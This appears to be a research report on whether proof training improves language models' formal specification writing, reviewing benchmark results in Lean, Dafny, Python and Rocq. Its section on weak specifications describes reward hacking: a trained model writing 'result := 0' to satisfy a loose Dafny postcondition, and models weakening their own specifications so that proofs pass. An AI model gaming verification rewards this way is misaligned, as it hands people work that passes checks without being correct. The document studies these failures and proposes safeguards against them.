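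Whether mathematical training improves specification writing probably depends on the kind of model. AlphaProof's tree search starts from a Lean statement and produces Lean tactics, so a better AlphaProof doesn't by itself write better specifications from English. But provers are becoming less specialized. When tested on the nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, a simple version of the system, Gemini 3.1 Pro with feedback from Lean, also solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. AlphaProof alone solved none. If developers train the same general model to prove theorems and to follow people's instructions, practice at one could affect the other.

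### Three different claims

The claim that mathematical training improves specification writing can mean three things, with different consequences for a developer. If proof reward alone is enough, the developer can improve specifications by using more computing power on proofs. If the improvement comes from the wider mathematical pipeline, somebody must keep supplying trusted translations, labels and corrections. If it comes from general progress, specifications will improve even in models that get no special mathematical training.

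| Claim | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Proof reward alone helps | A model trained only on Lean's verdicts writes more faithful specifications than it did before, even if the theorems it practised on were mistranslated. Errors about Lean should fall most. |
| The whole mathematical pipeline helps | Most of the gain disappears if developers keep the prover's training but remove the translator's. Translated theorems improve more than specifications for software. |
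| General model progress helps | New general models write better specifications in several formal languages, including languages that played little part in their proof training. Specialized provers do not share the gain. |

The prediction about mistranslated theorems is the most distinctive, because the proof reward doesn't depend on where a theorem came from. A developer could test it by training one copy of a model to prove faithfully translated theorems and another to prove equally difficult mistranslated ones, then comparing the specifications each copy writes with those of the original model. If both copies improved by the same amount, the gain would have come from proving. If only the first improved, faithful examples would matter, and the developer would again need someone to identify them.

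Results from the newest general models can't distinguish between these claims. Sosso and colleagues found that such models wrote valid specifications for most of CLEVER's problems, though this finding relies largely on the agents' own judgement of validity. In preliminary tests of proving alone, specialized models that write a whole proof at once did much worse than the general agents. We would expect this from general progress, but the general models also learned from mathematics, code and human feedback, and the audit did not separate these effects. Comparing an old model with a new one has the same problem, since everything about their training may differ.

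## What measurements of specification writing show

In May 2025, language models were far better at writing specifications than at proving that programs met them. Ye and colleagues gave ten general-purpose models one attempt at each of VERINA's 189 Lean tasks. The best, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a correct specification for 52.3%, but proved only 4.9% of the programs correct. Models built for theorem proving did somewhat better on proofs, with Goedel-Prover-V2 reaching 11.2%, but Ye and colleagues report no other results for these models.

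Evidently o3 learned to write specifications without first learning to prove programs correct in Lean. Proof scores have risen greatly since then. If skill at proofs carries over to writing specifications, specifications should have improved too.

### How VERINA scores a specification

VERINA's evaluator compares the model's precondition $\hat P$ and postcondition $\hat Q$ with the reference versions $P$ and $Q$. It tests four implications:

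| Implication | What is wrong if it fails |
|---|---|
| $P \Rightarrow \hat P$ | Too weak: the specification ignores some valid inputs |
| $\hat P \Rightarrow P$ | Too strict: it makes demands on invalid inputs |
| $P \wedge \hat Q \Rightarrow Q$ | Too weak: it permits a wrong output |
| $P \wedge Q \Rightarrow \hat Q$ | Too strict: it forbids a right output |

A language-model prover first tries to prove each implication for all inputs. According to Sosso and colleagues, it rarely determines whether the implication holds, so the evaluator usually uses test cases instead. The median task has five correct input-output pairs and 12 incorrect ones. The evaluator substitutes each pair's values into the implication and uses Lean to check whether it holds. If other variables remain, a testing tool tries many values for them. In a task like `Max`, the incorrect pair ([3,1,4,1,5], 100) would show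 that the weak specification permits a wrong output.

A specification gets credit if the tests show no difference from the reference, while a proof gets credit only if it covers every input. These different standards account for part of the gap between 52.3% and 4.9%.

VERINA's descriptions are unusually clear. Ye and colleagues rewrote short or ambiguous ones by hand, and the median length is 110 words. The score measures how well a model translates a clear description into a specification, which is easier than noticing that a request has two readings.

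### Proof scores since 2025

Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, compare published proof results on VERINA with those of their own system, EasyProver:

| System | Attempts per task | Proved | Proved or refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 | 4.9% | – |
| General models in a 2026 comparison | 128 | 10.6–19.6% | – |
| Specialized provers in the same comparison | 128 | 15.9–24.3% | – |
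| Prover trained to split goals into lemmas | 32 | 68.8% | – |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | – | 84.7% | 96.8% |
| EasyProver | 1 | – | 100% |

A refutation shows that the program breaks the reference specification on some input, so either the program or the specification is wrong. Aristotle refuted 23 of the 189 tasks. If the reference specification was wrong in some of these, a model that wrote a faithful specification would have lost credit.

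EasyProver runs Fable 5, a general model from Anthropic, with no additional training. An agent can hand parts of a proof to other agents, with up to 64 working at once, and can try many proof steps in Lean in parallel.

Such arrangements make a large difference. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues used a much simpler one in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*. A model wrote its own code for each VERINA task and then had up to 50 attempts at a proof, with Lean's error messages after each failure. Claude Opus 4.6 proved its code correct on 15.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 on 18.5%. When Sosso and colleagues audited the CLEVER benchmark, they ran Opus 4.6 as an agent that could inspect unfinished proofs and search Lean's library. It proved its code correct on 70 of the 78 tasks without known defects (89.7%). The benchmarks differ, but both consist of short programming problems, and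 additional training can't explain the difference because the model was the same.

Ganguly and colleagues also had an agent write specifications for 2,045 Rust programs translated into Lean. In a sample of 2,000 statements, EasyProver proved 84.1% of those about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts. These rates measure how hard the statements are to prove. A claim that a method returns 0 for an empty list may be true and easy to prove but cover very little of what the method should do.

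### The audit of CLEVER

CLEVER has a stricter test for specifications than VERINA does. Its 161 tasks come from HumanEval, and a model must prove in Lean that the specification it writes is equivalent to a hidden reference specification. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best system did this for 3 tasks.

In their 2026 audit, Sosso and colleagues used three agent systems, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. A second agent from the same system compared each new specification with the reference. If it could not prove them equivalent, it reported that it had failed, that one of them was wrong, or that both were defensible readings of the description.

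The researchers called a specification *valid* if this second agent found no fault in it, even if it differed from the reference, and *accepted* if the agent proved the equivalence. The table counts a task as a success if any of a system's runs succeeded.

| Model | Valid | Accepted | Accepted, among the 80 tasks with a sound reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 (98.8%) | 67 (41.6%) | 65 (81.3%) |
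| GPT-5.4 | 150 (93.2%) | 60 (37.3%) | 58 (72.5%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 (87.0%) | 46 (28.6%) | 44 (55.0%) |

Claude had three runs and the other models had two. Claude's last run allowed up to four specifications for each task still unmatched. In single runs over all 161 tasks, 75.2% to 97.5% of the specifications were valid.

Most of the gap between the first two columns comes from the benchmark. The reference specification was faulty in 80 tasks, and in one more it relied on a faulty definition. In another 13 tasks the reference was sound, but the description also allowed a different reading, so choosing that reading was not an error. Claude matched the reference on 65 of the remaining 67 tasks.

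In 48 of the 80 faulty references, the mistake was in how the author had written the Lean. The most common pattern, in 15 tasks, was an "and" where the author needed "if … then". For `Max`, it would look like this:

- Correct: if the array is non-empty, the result is one of its elements.
- Faulty: the array is non-empty, and the result is one of its elements.

The faulty version is false for the empty array whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it. In 12 tasks, Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently than the author intended. Another 21 references were based on a misreading of the description.

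Claude's own mistakes, by contrast, were almost never about Lean. Most were missing constraints, which make a specification too weak. This would fit the idea that practice with proofs teaches a model Lean but not what to include in a specification, though practice with ordinary code could have the same effect.

### How far to trust the agents' verdicts

The 98.8% figure depends on agents judging specifications written by their own system. If the second agent misread a description in the same way as the first, the faulty specification would count as valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected solutions only from Claude, the strongest system, and found its classifications reliable in all cases. The CLEVER team accepted the verdicts on the references and the differing readings but did not review the specifications that the agents wrote.

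Results from GPT-5.4 and Kimi, which played no part in the final classification, further support the verdicts on the references. At least one of the two models had flagged the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 tasks with a faulty reference or definition.

The 80 tasks with a sound reference allow a more cautious estimate of Claude's skill. Lean confirmed that Claude's specification matched the reference on 65 of them, and Claude's agents considered its specification valid on 78. Claude therefore probably produced a faithful specification at least once on between 81% and 98% of these tasks. With one attempt and a minimal prompt, the corresponding figures were 73% and 88%. The other tasks can't be checked this way because their references are faulty, so a match would not show that a specification is faithful.

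Even a proof of equivalence can be empty. If $P(f,x)$ means that program $f$ satisfies the reference on input $x$, and $Q(f,x)$ means the same for the model's specification, CLEVER asks for a proof of

$$\forall f.\ \big(\forall x.\ P(f,x)\big) \leftrightarrow \big(\forall x.\ Q(f,x)\big)$$

If no program can satisfy either specification on every input, both sides of the equivalence are false for every $f$, so the equivalence holds. For example, two specifications that wrongly forbid every result for an empty array would count as equivalent even if they disagreed about all other arrays. Claude's two accepted specifications outside the 80 sound tasks were of this kind.

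In the 13 tasks with a second reading, the readings most often differed on what should happen at the edge of the permitted inputs. Sosso and colleagues tried to recover the reference's reading by asking Claude for every admissible one. Claude wrote 290 specifications for 105 tasks. Fifteen of them, spread over 11 tasks, matched the reference. A "valid" specification is therefore a defensible reading of the text, and, as Lahiri argues, only the user can say whether it is what they wanted.

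The audit also tested whether proving exposes a bad specification. The agents wrote programs from the reference specifications and tried to prove the programs correct. Of the 81 tasks with a faulty reference or definition, Claude succeeded on 34, GPT-5.4 on 33 and Kimi on 24. They succeeded more often when the fault made the specification weaker. For each of these successes, a prover would have earned its full reward with no sign that the specification was wrong.

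### The figure of 39.5% for GPT-5

Experiments on nearly the same problems gave a much less favourable result. GPT-5 wrote contracts, each consisting of a precondition and a postcondition expressed as Python assertions. Dai and colleagues report that only 39.5% of the contracts that raised no false alarm rejected every faulty program.

Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, ran the original experiment on the 164 problems of HumanEval+. The chat version of GPT-5 wrote ten contracts for each problem, working only from the function's name, inputs and description. The researchers then applied two tests:

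- **No false alarm:** CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs violating an assertion, had 60 seconds to find one on which the correct program breaks the contract, or one that the contract allows but the problem excludes. A contract passed if CrossHair found nothing, which is weaker than a proof.
- **Rejecting faulty programs:** An earlier version of ChatGPT had written a median of 55 faulty programs per problem. The contract had to reject all of them when run on inputs known to expose their faults.

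GPT-5's contracts passed the false-alarm test 81.1% of the time. In the caption of its results table, the paper describes the 39.5% figure as a share of the contracts that passed that test, as Dai and colleagues do, but in the text it describes the figure as the share of *all* contracts that passed both tests.

Other rows of the same table show that the text must be right. Another model, CodeQwen 2.5, wrote 1,640 contracts with an older prompt that asked only for postconditions. About 189 of these (11.5%) raised no false alarm, and the table gives 4.6% as the share that rejected every faulty program. The table also reports at least one such contract for each of 16 problems. If the 4.6% were a share of the 189, there would be only about 9 such contracts, too few to cover 16 problems. If it is a share of all 1,640, there are about 75, which is enough.

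GPT-5's 39.5% is therefore almost certainly a share of all its contracts. Among those that raised no false alarm, the share that rejected every faulty program is

$$\frac{39.5}{81.1} \approx 49\%$$

The corrected figure is still far below the 98.8% from the CLEVER audit, for several reasons. GPT-5 is an older model and had no chance to revise its answers, and a contract failed if it accepted even one of 55 wrong programs. The audit's agents looked for faults by reasoning, without running specifications against a large collection of wrong programs. The two results are compatible if many specifications look right to a reader but still let some bugs through.

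For example, one task is to return the largest prime factor of a number that is greater than 1 and not prime. With the older prompt, a model wrote a postcondition that only required the result to be a prime that divides the number. For 12, this postcondition accepts 2 as well as the correct answer, 3. The model also left out the precondition, so CrossHair raised a false alarm for the input 1, which the task excludes.

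With the older prompt, only 13.0% of GPT-5's specifications raised no false alarm. The same model reached 81.1% when the prompt also asked for preconditions.

### Specifications in Rocq

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, report the lowest scores, again on HumanEval's 164 problems. Six models received each problem's description and a correct program, then wrote a specification in Rocq, a proof assistant with a longer history in program verification than Lean. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then tried to prove that each specification permitted every correct output in the tests, about 756 per problem. A specification failed if Gemini could prove that it permitted any of ten wrong outputs.

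Gemini's own specifications did best, but only 46 of 164 (28.0%) passed. Yang and colleagues had also written a specification for every problem, and Gemini could prove all the correct outputs for only 50 of those (30.5%). An expert would therefore have scored little better than the model, so the low scores largely reflect what Gemini could prove.

Every specification that passed the tests with correct outputs also passed the tests with wrong outputs. This is only limited evidence that weak specifications were rare, because each problem had just ten wrong outputs, and Gemini's judgment that a specification excluded one was enough without a proof.

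The experiment is still useful because it measured both specification writing and proof in the same models. The last column shows how often each model proved that an expert's specification permitted the first correct output.

| Model | Own specifications that compile | Own specifications that pass | Proofs about expert specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.0% | 28.0% | 75.6% |
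| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 15.2% | 61.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.8% | 14.6% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 4.3% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.5% | 1.8% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.9% | 1.2% | 47.0% |

Better provers tended to write better specifications. The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.77, where 1 would mean that both columns rank the models in the same order. With only six models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in ten. DeepSeek-V3.1, the clearest exception, proved more than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but wrote the fewest specifications that passed, mainly because over 90% of its specifications didn't compile.

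We would most expect practice in a formal language to reduce errors of that kind, but giving the model a compiler also reduces them. In the CLEVER audit, where agents could check their work in Lean as they went, all three systems produced a specification that compiled for every task.

### Why rising scores don't reveal their cause

Mathematical training can raise a specification score without improving a single specification. Let $q$ be the share of a model's specifications that are equivalent to the reference, and $v$ the probability that the prover used in scoring can prove an equivalence that holds. A benchmark like CLEVER reports roughly

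$$\text{score} = q \times v$$

If the share of correct specifications stays at 60% while better provers raise $v$ from 0.05 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 54%. On CLEVER, the best result rose from 3 tasks in 2025 to 59 in Claude's first run. Better specifications may account for much of that increase, but the original evaluation also used weaker provers and limited each attempt to ten minutes, so we can't determine how much from the two scores.

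Scores based on tests are less exposed to this problem, because running a test requires no proof, but they have other weaknesses. HumanEval has been public since 2021, and newer models may have seen more solutions and discussions of its problems. Newer evaluations also tend to give models more attempts, better tools and more careful prompts. The jump from 13.0% to 81.1% with a new prompt is larger than most differences between models.

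General progress in models may also explain why specification writing has improved. Lahiri reports that GPT-4 wrote substantially more accurate and more discriminating postconditions than GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, and takes this as a sign that specifications improve with a model's overall ability. All three models came out before AlphaProof's result at the 2024 Olympiad, so specification writing was improving before training on proof checkers had achieved much. Comparisons between later models can't isolate one cause either, because their training differs in many other ways.

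The Re:Form experiments in Dafny come closer to a controlled test because they compared the same model before and after training. When Yan and colleagues rewarded their largest model only for verification, far more of its programs passed the verifier, but its specifications were hardly stronger than before. That model chose its own specifications, so the effect might be different in mathematical training, where someone else fixes the statement.

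### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would take several copies of one general model and train each further in a different way. Only one copy would train on proofs with a reward based on whether Lean accepts them.

| Copy | Additional training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | Shows how well the model wrote specifications before |
| Proof reward | Attempts to prove fixed Lean statements, rewarded by Lean | Tests the claim |
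| Lean examples | Imitation of correct Lean proofs, with no reward | Shows the effect of knowing Lean better |
| Other reward | Logic puzzles with checkable answers, using the same computing power | Shows the effect of practice in reasoning |

The training data must not contain program specifications, comparisons between formal statements or translations from ordinary language, because a gain could then come from practising the tested skill.

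All the copies would then write specifications for the same unpublished problems, with the same tools and number of attempts. The problems should include theorems, existing programs and user requests. Some requests should be ambiguous, and the copies should get credit for pointing out the second reading. They should write some specifications in Lean and others in Dafny or Python, because a model that has only become more fluent in Lean would probably improve mainly there.

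The scores would have to be independent of the prover. Before the experiment, whoever wrote each problem would write down what they want and list outputs that a faithful specification must permit or forbid. Two experts would then judge each specification without knowing which copy had written it, and a third would settle disagreements. The experts would record separately whether each specification compiles, whether it is too weak and whether it is too strict. They should also try unusual outputs, such as an empty list.

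Existing benchmarks are too small to reliably detect a modest effect of proof training on specification writing. Suppose training on proofs changes 10% of a model's specifications from unfaithful to faithful and 5% from faithful to unfaithful, a net gain of 5 percentage points. An experiment would need about 470 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the 5% significance level. With CLEVER's 161 problems, the chance would be about 37%.

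Judging the work of four copies on 470 problems would require 3,760 readings. At 15 minutes per reading and $100 an hour for an expert, this would cost about $94,000. Reinforcement learning can give different results when repeated, so the researchers should train more than one copy on proofs. Judging each extra copy would cost about $23,500.

If the copy trained on proofs wrote more faithful specifications than all the others, both in Lean and in other languages, proof reward alone would have improved specification writing. If more of its specifications compiled but no more of them were faithful, it would only have learned Lean. If the copy trained on puzzles improved just as much, the benefit would come from practice in reasoning, not from proofs in particular. An improvement close to zero would be harder to generalize, because a larger model, or one trained for longer, might still gain.

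## What models do when trained against weak specifications

A reward that ranks specifications well before training may rank them badly once a model has learned to raise it. The best-documented failure of this kind comes from a model trained to write programs rather than specifications. In the May 2026 master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan trained a model to write Dafny programs that meet given specifications. The model earned some of its reward by exploiting specifications that were too weak, which Tan calls specification hacking.

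### Programs written for weak specifications

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems, and used another 265 for validation. Each task gave the model a description, a Dafny specification and an empty method to fill in. A program earned a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it only compiled. It earned 0 if it did neither, changed a `requires` or `ensures` clause, or told Dafny to skip part of the proof.

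The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. The thesis gives these figures as 2.2% and 58.1%, but they aren't pass rates, because they include a credit of 0.1 for each program that compiled but didn't verify. If $p$ is the share that verified and all the others compiled, then $p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.581$, so $p \approx 0.534$. If none of the others compiled, $p = 0.581$. So between 53% and 58% of the programs verified at the peak. By the end of the run, the average reward had reached 0.752 on the training tasks but had fallen to 0.539 on the validation tasks.

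To see what the model had learned, Tan read its answers to five validation tasks at successive checkpoints. The answers had become short and had settled into repeated templates. Tan traced the high rewards to three causes:

- A task called Cowbell Packing required only that the result be at least 0. The model wrote `result := 0`, and Dafny verified it.
- A task about the area of a farm came with a helper function that contained the formula for the answer, and the postcondition referred to that function. The model called the function instead of working out the formula.
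- The 0.1 for compiling encouraged programs that compiled but did not verify.

Only the Cowbell Packing program is wrong. The farm program returns the right area, so it would satisfy a user, but the model earned full reward for it without having to devise a solution.

Tan's automatic check could not catch either program. It looked for changed specifications and commands that bypass the verifier, and `result := 0` involves neither. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the 58.1% came from weak specifications.

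Exploitable tasks can dominate the early part of training. The group-relative method learns from a task only if the attempts earn different rewards. With an all-or-nothing reward and a probability $p$ that each attempt verifies, a group of $K$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

Tan used groups of eight attempts at the same task. If the model solves an honest task 1% of the time, about 8% of its groups are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures. If it finds a loophole in another task 30% of the time, about 94% of its groups for that task are mixed. The model therefore gets far more practice at exploiting the loophole than at solving the honest task.

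### What the filter removed

Tan then used a larger benchmark of 2,334 Dafny tasks, 677 of them from APPS. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task from 0 to 3 on how faithful its specification was, how much of the solution it leaked, and how difficult it was. Tan kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty, and deliberately allowed some leakage. This left 1,149 tasks, including 196 from APPS. The filter removed easy tasks as well as unfaithful ones, so not all of the removed APPS tasks were exploitable.

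The filter could still let through a specification with a small gap, or one that the rating model misread. Tan does not report how many exploitable tasks remained. A developer could test for the crudest loopholes directly by trying programs such as `result := 0` on every task and discarding any task where Dafny accepts one.

The abstract says that training on the filtered tasks improved the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. Those numbers are the final results of two different models:

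| Model and attempts | Tasks | Measure | Before | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, one attempt | APPS | Average reward | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, one attempt | Filtered | Average reward | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| 30 billion parameters, up to four attempts | Filtered | Share verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The larger model also saw Dafny's error messages after each failure. It improved from 5.4% to 31.1%, and Tan cautions that comparing it with the smaller model does not isolate the effect of the extra attempts.

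We also cannot compare either figure with the 58.1%, because it comes from different tasks. The smaller model could have earned lower rewards after filtering because there were fewer loopholes, because the problems were harder, or because Tan introduced a new answer format at the same time.

### A fixed specification and a written one

In Tan's experiment, the specifications were fixed before training. The model could exploit only the weaknesses that someone else had left, and a developer could remove the tasks with weak specifications in advance. A model that writes specifications can introduce a weakness into any task. The proxy reward stays fixed in that case, and the model can exploit a clause that no test covers, or a mistake that a judge overlooks, in the same way as `ensures result >= 0`.

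Developers can enforce a fixed specification strictly. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give partial credit for the share of proof obligations that a program meets. They count the obligations before the model starts, so that it can't earn credit by setting itself easier ones. An audit then compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for unproved assumptions:

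| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Verified after changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

Training with this reward raised a 35-billion-parameter model's verification rate on unseen DafnyBench programs from 66.1% to 93.5%. The audit ensures that the model proves the specification it is given, but not that the specification is correct, so `result := 0` would still receive the full reward for Cowbell Packing.

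### One model for the specification and the proof

If the same model writes the specification and the proof, it can make the proof easier by weakening the specification. For example, a method might sort a list by inserting each element of the input `s` into its place in a new list `r`. The code is correct, and the model has to add a postcondition and the loop invariants that prove it.

| Postcondition | Wrong result it permits for [3,1,2] | What the invariants must say |
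|---|---|---|
| `true` | Any list | Nothing about the result |
| `r` is as long as `s` | [9,9,9] | How many elements `r` has so far |
| `r` is in order | [ ] | That `r` stays in order, and where the next element belongs |
| `r` is in order and has the same elements as `s` | None | All of the above about order, and that `r` holds exactly the elements read so far |

Dafny can verify the method with any of these postconditions, so a reward for verification favours whichever one the model can prove most often. If the model also writes the code, it can satisfy "`r` is in order" with `r := []` and no loop.

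Even a small difference in how often weak and faithful specifications verify compounds over repeated training. Suppose 10% of a model's specifications are weak and always verify, while faithful ones verify 30% of the time. If the developer keeps only the verified answers and trains the model to produce the same mix, the weak share rises to 27% after one round, 55% after two and 80% after three. Better proof skills would slow this growth, but the weak share keeps rising as long as faithful specifications verify less often than weak ones.

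Yan and colleagues observed the effect of this incentive when they rewarded Re:Form only for verification. In their training curve, the share of specifications at least as strong as the reference kept falling, although their smallest and largest models ended slightly above where they started.

Machine-generated datasets have the same problem. *ExVerus* (2026), a paper on repairing proofs in Verus, a verifier for Rust, found many tasks whose preconditions and postconditions made the programs trivial to verify. A language model judged each task five times, and a majority vote left 67 usable tasks.

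### Other rewards under training

We need a measure outside the reward to tell whether training has exploited it. For SpecRL, one such measure is the share of specifications that imply the reference. Huang and colleagues found that this share rose at all four model sizes and doubled from 2.93% to 5.87% for single attempts by the largest model. This is the best evidence that a model can train on a test-based reward without exploiting it, at least when the reward also requires verification. But the comparison covers only the starting model and one selected checkpoint, so it does not show whether reward and quality would have diverged later.

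Results for other rewards are less encouraging. Shebzukhov's model exploited its round-trip reward by putting hints in theorem names. ReForm's model judge was more reliable, although it approved more of the trained model's miniF2F statements than people did. The experiments with solver-checked round trips and votes did not use them as rewards, so they don't show how reliable such checks remain during training.

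### Safeguards

Before training, SpecRL chooses a fixed set of altered outputs to expose gaps in the *dataset's* specifications. The model in training may develop other weaknesses that these tests were not designed to find. A developer could repeat the search for gaps on the model's latest specifications every few hundred steps. Ten refreshes might cost about $2,500, based on the cost of SpecRL's original tests. The developer would also need a separate set of tests that never changes, because scores on refreshed tests are not comparable over time.

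Tests that the model never sees are another safeguard. Ma and colleagues gave an agent real software issues and asked it for both a patch for the project and a verified program that models the behaviour the patch should produce. The project's hidden tests graded the patch. In one version, a second model trained only to write proof annotations helped with the proofs.

| On unseen issues | Verified, before | Verified, best | Patch passes, before | Patch passes, best |
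|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the proof model | 76.1% | 88.1% | 59.6% | 72.5% |
| Without it | 84.4% | 89.9% | 62.4% | 68.8% |

Without the proof model, verification improved but the patch results showed no clear trend over training, which a developer who watched only the verification rate would have missed. The experiment isn't a clean test of verification as a proxy, because the hidden tests also contributed to the training reward. A clean test would need some runs that use the hidden tests only for measurement.

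A third safeguard is to keep whoever writes the specification from seeing the tests, since they might copy a fault in a test into the specification. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) has one agent write an executable Lean specification from the task description and the existing code. Another agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. If the specification gives a different result from a test, Lean can certify the conflict.

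The researchers tested SpecGuard on software tasks whose tests they had deliberately corrupted. With GPT-5.6 Sol in all three roles, SpecGuard certified 51.1% of the conflicts and wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1% of cases. A model judge that read the code and the tests missed 39.8% of the conflicts. SpecGuard gave no verdict on 34.9% of the tasks, and it raised more false alarms than the judge on sound tasks (6.0% against 2.3%). In a manual audit, 52 of 60 certificates rested on faithful translations.

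Biyani and Dvijotham used SpecGuard to check tasks, not to train a model, but a developer could use it to find faulty tests before using them in a reward. It would not remove every shared mistake, since the same model fills all three roles. It could also flag a valid test as faulty when a request allows several outputs, because its executable specification computes only one of them.

### Evidence that a proxy still works

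A developer could test whether a proxy keeps tracking faithfulness by saving the model at regular intervals during training and having each version write specifications for the same unseen tasks. Experts would judge whether each specification is faithful, without knowing its score or which version wrote it. The developer would then track the share of faithful specifications, both among all of them and among those that earned full reward.

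During training, the share of all specifications that are faithful can rise while the share of fully rewarded specifications that are faithful falls. Suppose that 40% of specifications earn full reward early in training, and 90% of those are faithful. Later, 80% earn full reward, but only 60% of those are faithful. If no other specifications are faithful, the overall faithful share has risen from 36% to 48%, so training on the proxy has improved the model. But the share of specifications that earn full reward and are wrong has risen from 4% to 32%, which makes the proxy much less reliable for deciding which specifications to accept.

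The evidence for a proxy would be strongest if the overall share of faithful specifications rose up to the last checkpoint and the share among fully rewarded specifications did not fall. If reward keeps rising while the overall share levels off or falls, the model is learning to satisfy the proxy without writing faithful specifications more often. Experts would need to judge about 32 fully rewarded specifications from each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in their faithful share from 90% to 60%, at the 5% significance level. They would need about 200 from each to detect a fall from 90% to 80%.

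The run also has to be long enough for rare exploits to appear. If a model finds a loophole once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 56% chance of finding it in an iteration of 8,192 attempts, and over a 99.9% chance within ten iterations. If the attempt that exploits the loophole is the only success in a group of 32, it gets an advantage of about 5.6, the highest possible for a group of that size. A proxy that looks sound at an early checkpoint may therefore fail soon afterwards.

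## Whether results on small functions hold for large systems

The best scores for specification writing come from functions of a few lines, each with a description that covers most of what the function should do. A web browser has millions of lines, and nobody has decided what it should do in every situation. Results on small functions carry over to such a system only if somebody wants something definite from it and a formula about the code can express what they want.

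### Systems with no specification to write down

Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, argues in its essay *Specifications Don't Exist* that verifying a large program can be expensive without being difficult. Researchers have verified one compiler, so verifying the widely used compiler GCC would mostly take money. A browser is different, because nobody knows how to state what a correct one does. According to the essay, outside a few fields such as compilers, cryptography and small operating-system kernels, no precise and coherent specification exists, even in somebody's head.

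Its main example is PDF, which has a well-maintained standard and many programs that read it. When a PDF file doesn't open, people tend to blame the program, so every program repairs faulty files, each slightly differently. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF. That specification describes neither what existing programs do nor what anyone agrees they should do. Galois can't classify most files in a large collection as good or bad.

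Clients are often just as unsure about their own systems. When Galois asks them whether a specification should allow some behaviour, they may say they have never thought about that situation.

If Galois is right, the set $I$ of intended behaviour has no definite boundary. The user accepts some input-output pairs, rejects others and has no opinion about the rest. If $A$ is the set of accepted pairs and $B$ the set of rejected ones, the most we can ask of a specification $S$ is

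$$A \subseteq S \quad\text{and}\quad S \cap B = \emptyset$$

Many different specifications meet both conditions. A developer can still reward a model for meeting the conditions on known examples. But a model that makes up a rule for an undecided case without telling the user would earn the same reward as one that leaves the case open, and the user may later dislike the rule.

PDF may be unusually hard to specify because many competing organizations make PDF readers. A company that owns its whole system can decide how it should behave wherever the specification leaves that open. Galois also concedes that most systems follow some formal specification in their core functions, and that the systems that are easy to specify today became so through half a century of work on specification tools. The essay therefore gives good reasons to think complete specifications are rare, but weaker reasons to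 think they are impossible.

### Short properties that fit many programs

A system without a complete specification can still have useful properties that are easy to state. Memory safety, for example, requires that a program read and write only memory it has allocated and not yet freed. This requirement is the same for a browser and a PDF reader, so it can be stated without deciding what either program is for. Galois cites the Rust compiler, which checks safe Rust programs for memory errors.

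Experts can spend months getting a property like this right, because thousands of programs will reuse it, so models don't have to write it again for each one. On this view, the lack of an exact reward for specification writing matters less, because a few reusable properties would prevent many serious failures.

But such properties exclude only one kind of failure. A `Max` method that returns 100 for [3,1,4,1,5] can be memory-safe. To exclude that result, somebody has to write a property specific to `Max`.

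### Property tests from ordinary projects

Many engineers already write properties of their own programs. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) collected *property-based tests* from public Python projects. Such a test states a rule, for example that sorting a list returns the same elements in order, and a tool tries the rule on many random inputs. A 24-hour search found 54,345 tests, most of them copies. After removing duplicates, the researchers released 7,413 tests from 497 repositories. These tests are partial specifications, and the engineers who wrote them had no plans to prove them.

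AI agents then translated the tests, and the code they test, into Lean. They succeeded for 2,623 tests (35%) and often produced several versions of the same test, giving 9,415 problems in all. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4) tried to prove samples of 100 easy and 100 hard problems. On average they solved 70% of the easy ones and 49% of the hard ones.

Those scores measure only the ability to prove statements, because the statements were fixed before the models started. Building the benchmark also required writing specifications, but the researchers checked the translations mainly by compiling them and computing a "structural faithfulness" score, which compares features such as parameters and assertions in the original and the translation. The median score was 0.65 out of 1.

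Dougherty and colleagues describe an incorrect translation that still scored 0.75. The original program stores alerts under reference codes. A new alert replaces an old one with the same code, and a cancellation deletes an alert. In the Lean version, the alerts have no content and the program only adds them to a list. The theorem is that adding the alerts from a list one by one produces the same list. This is true and easy to prove, but it doesn't cover replacement or cancellation.

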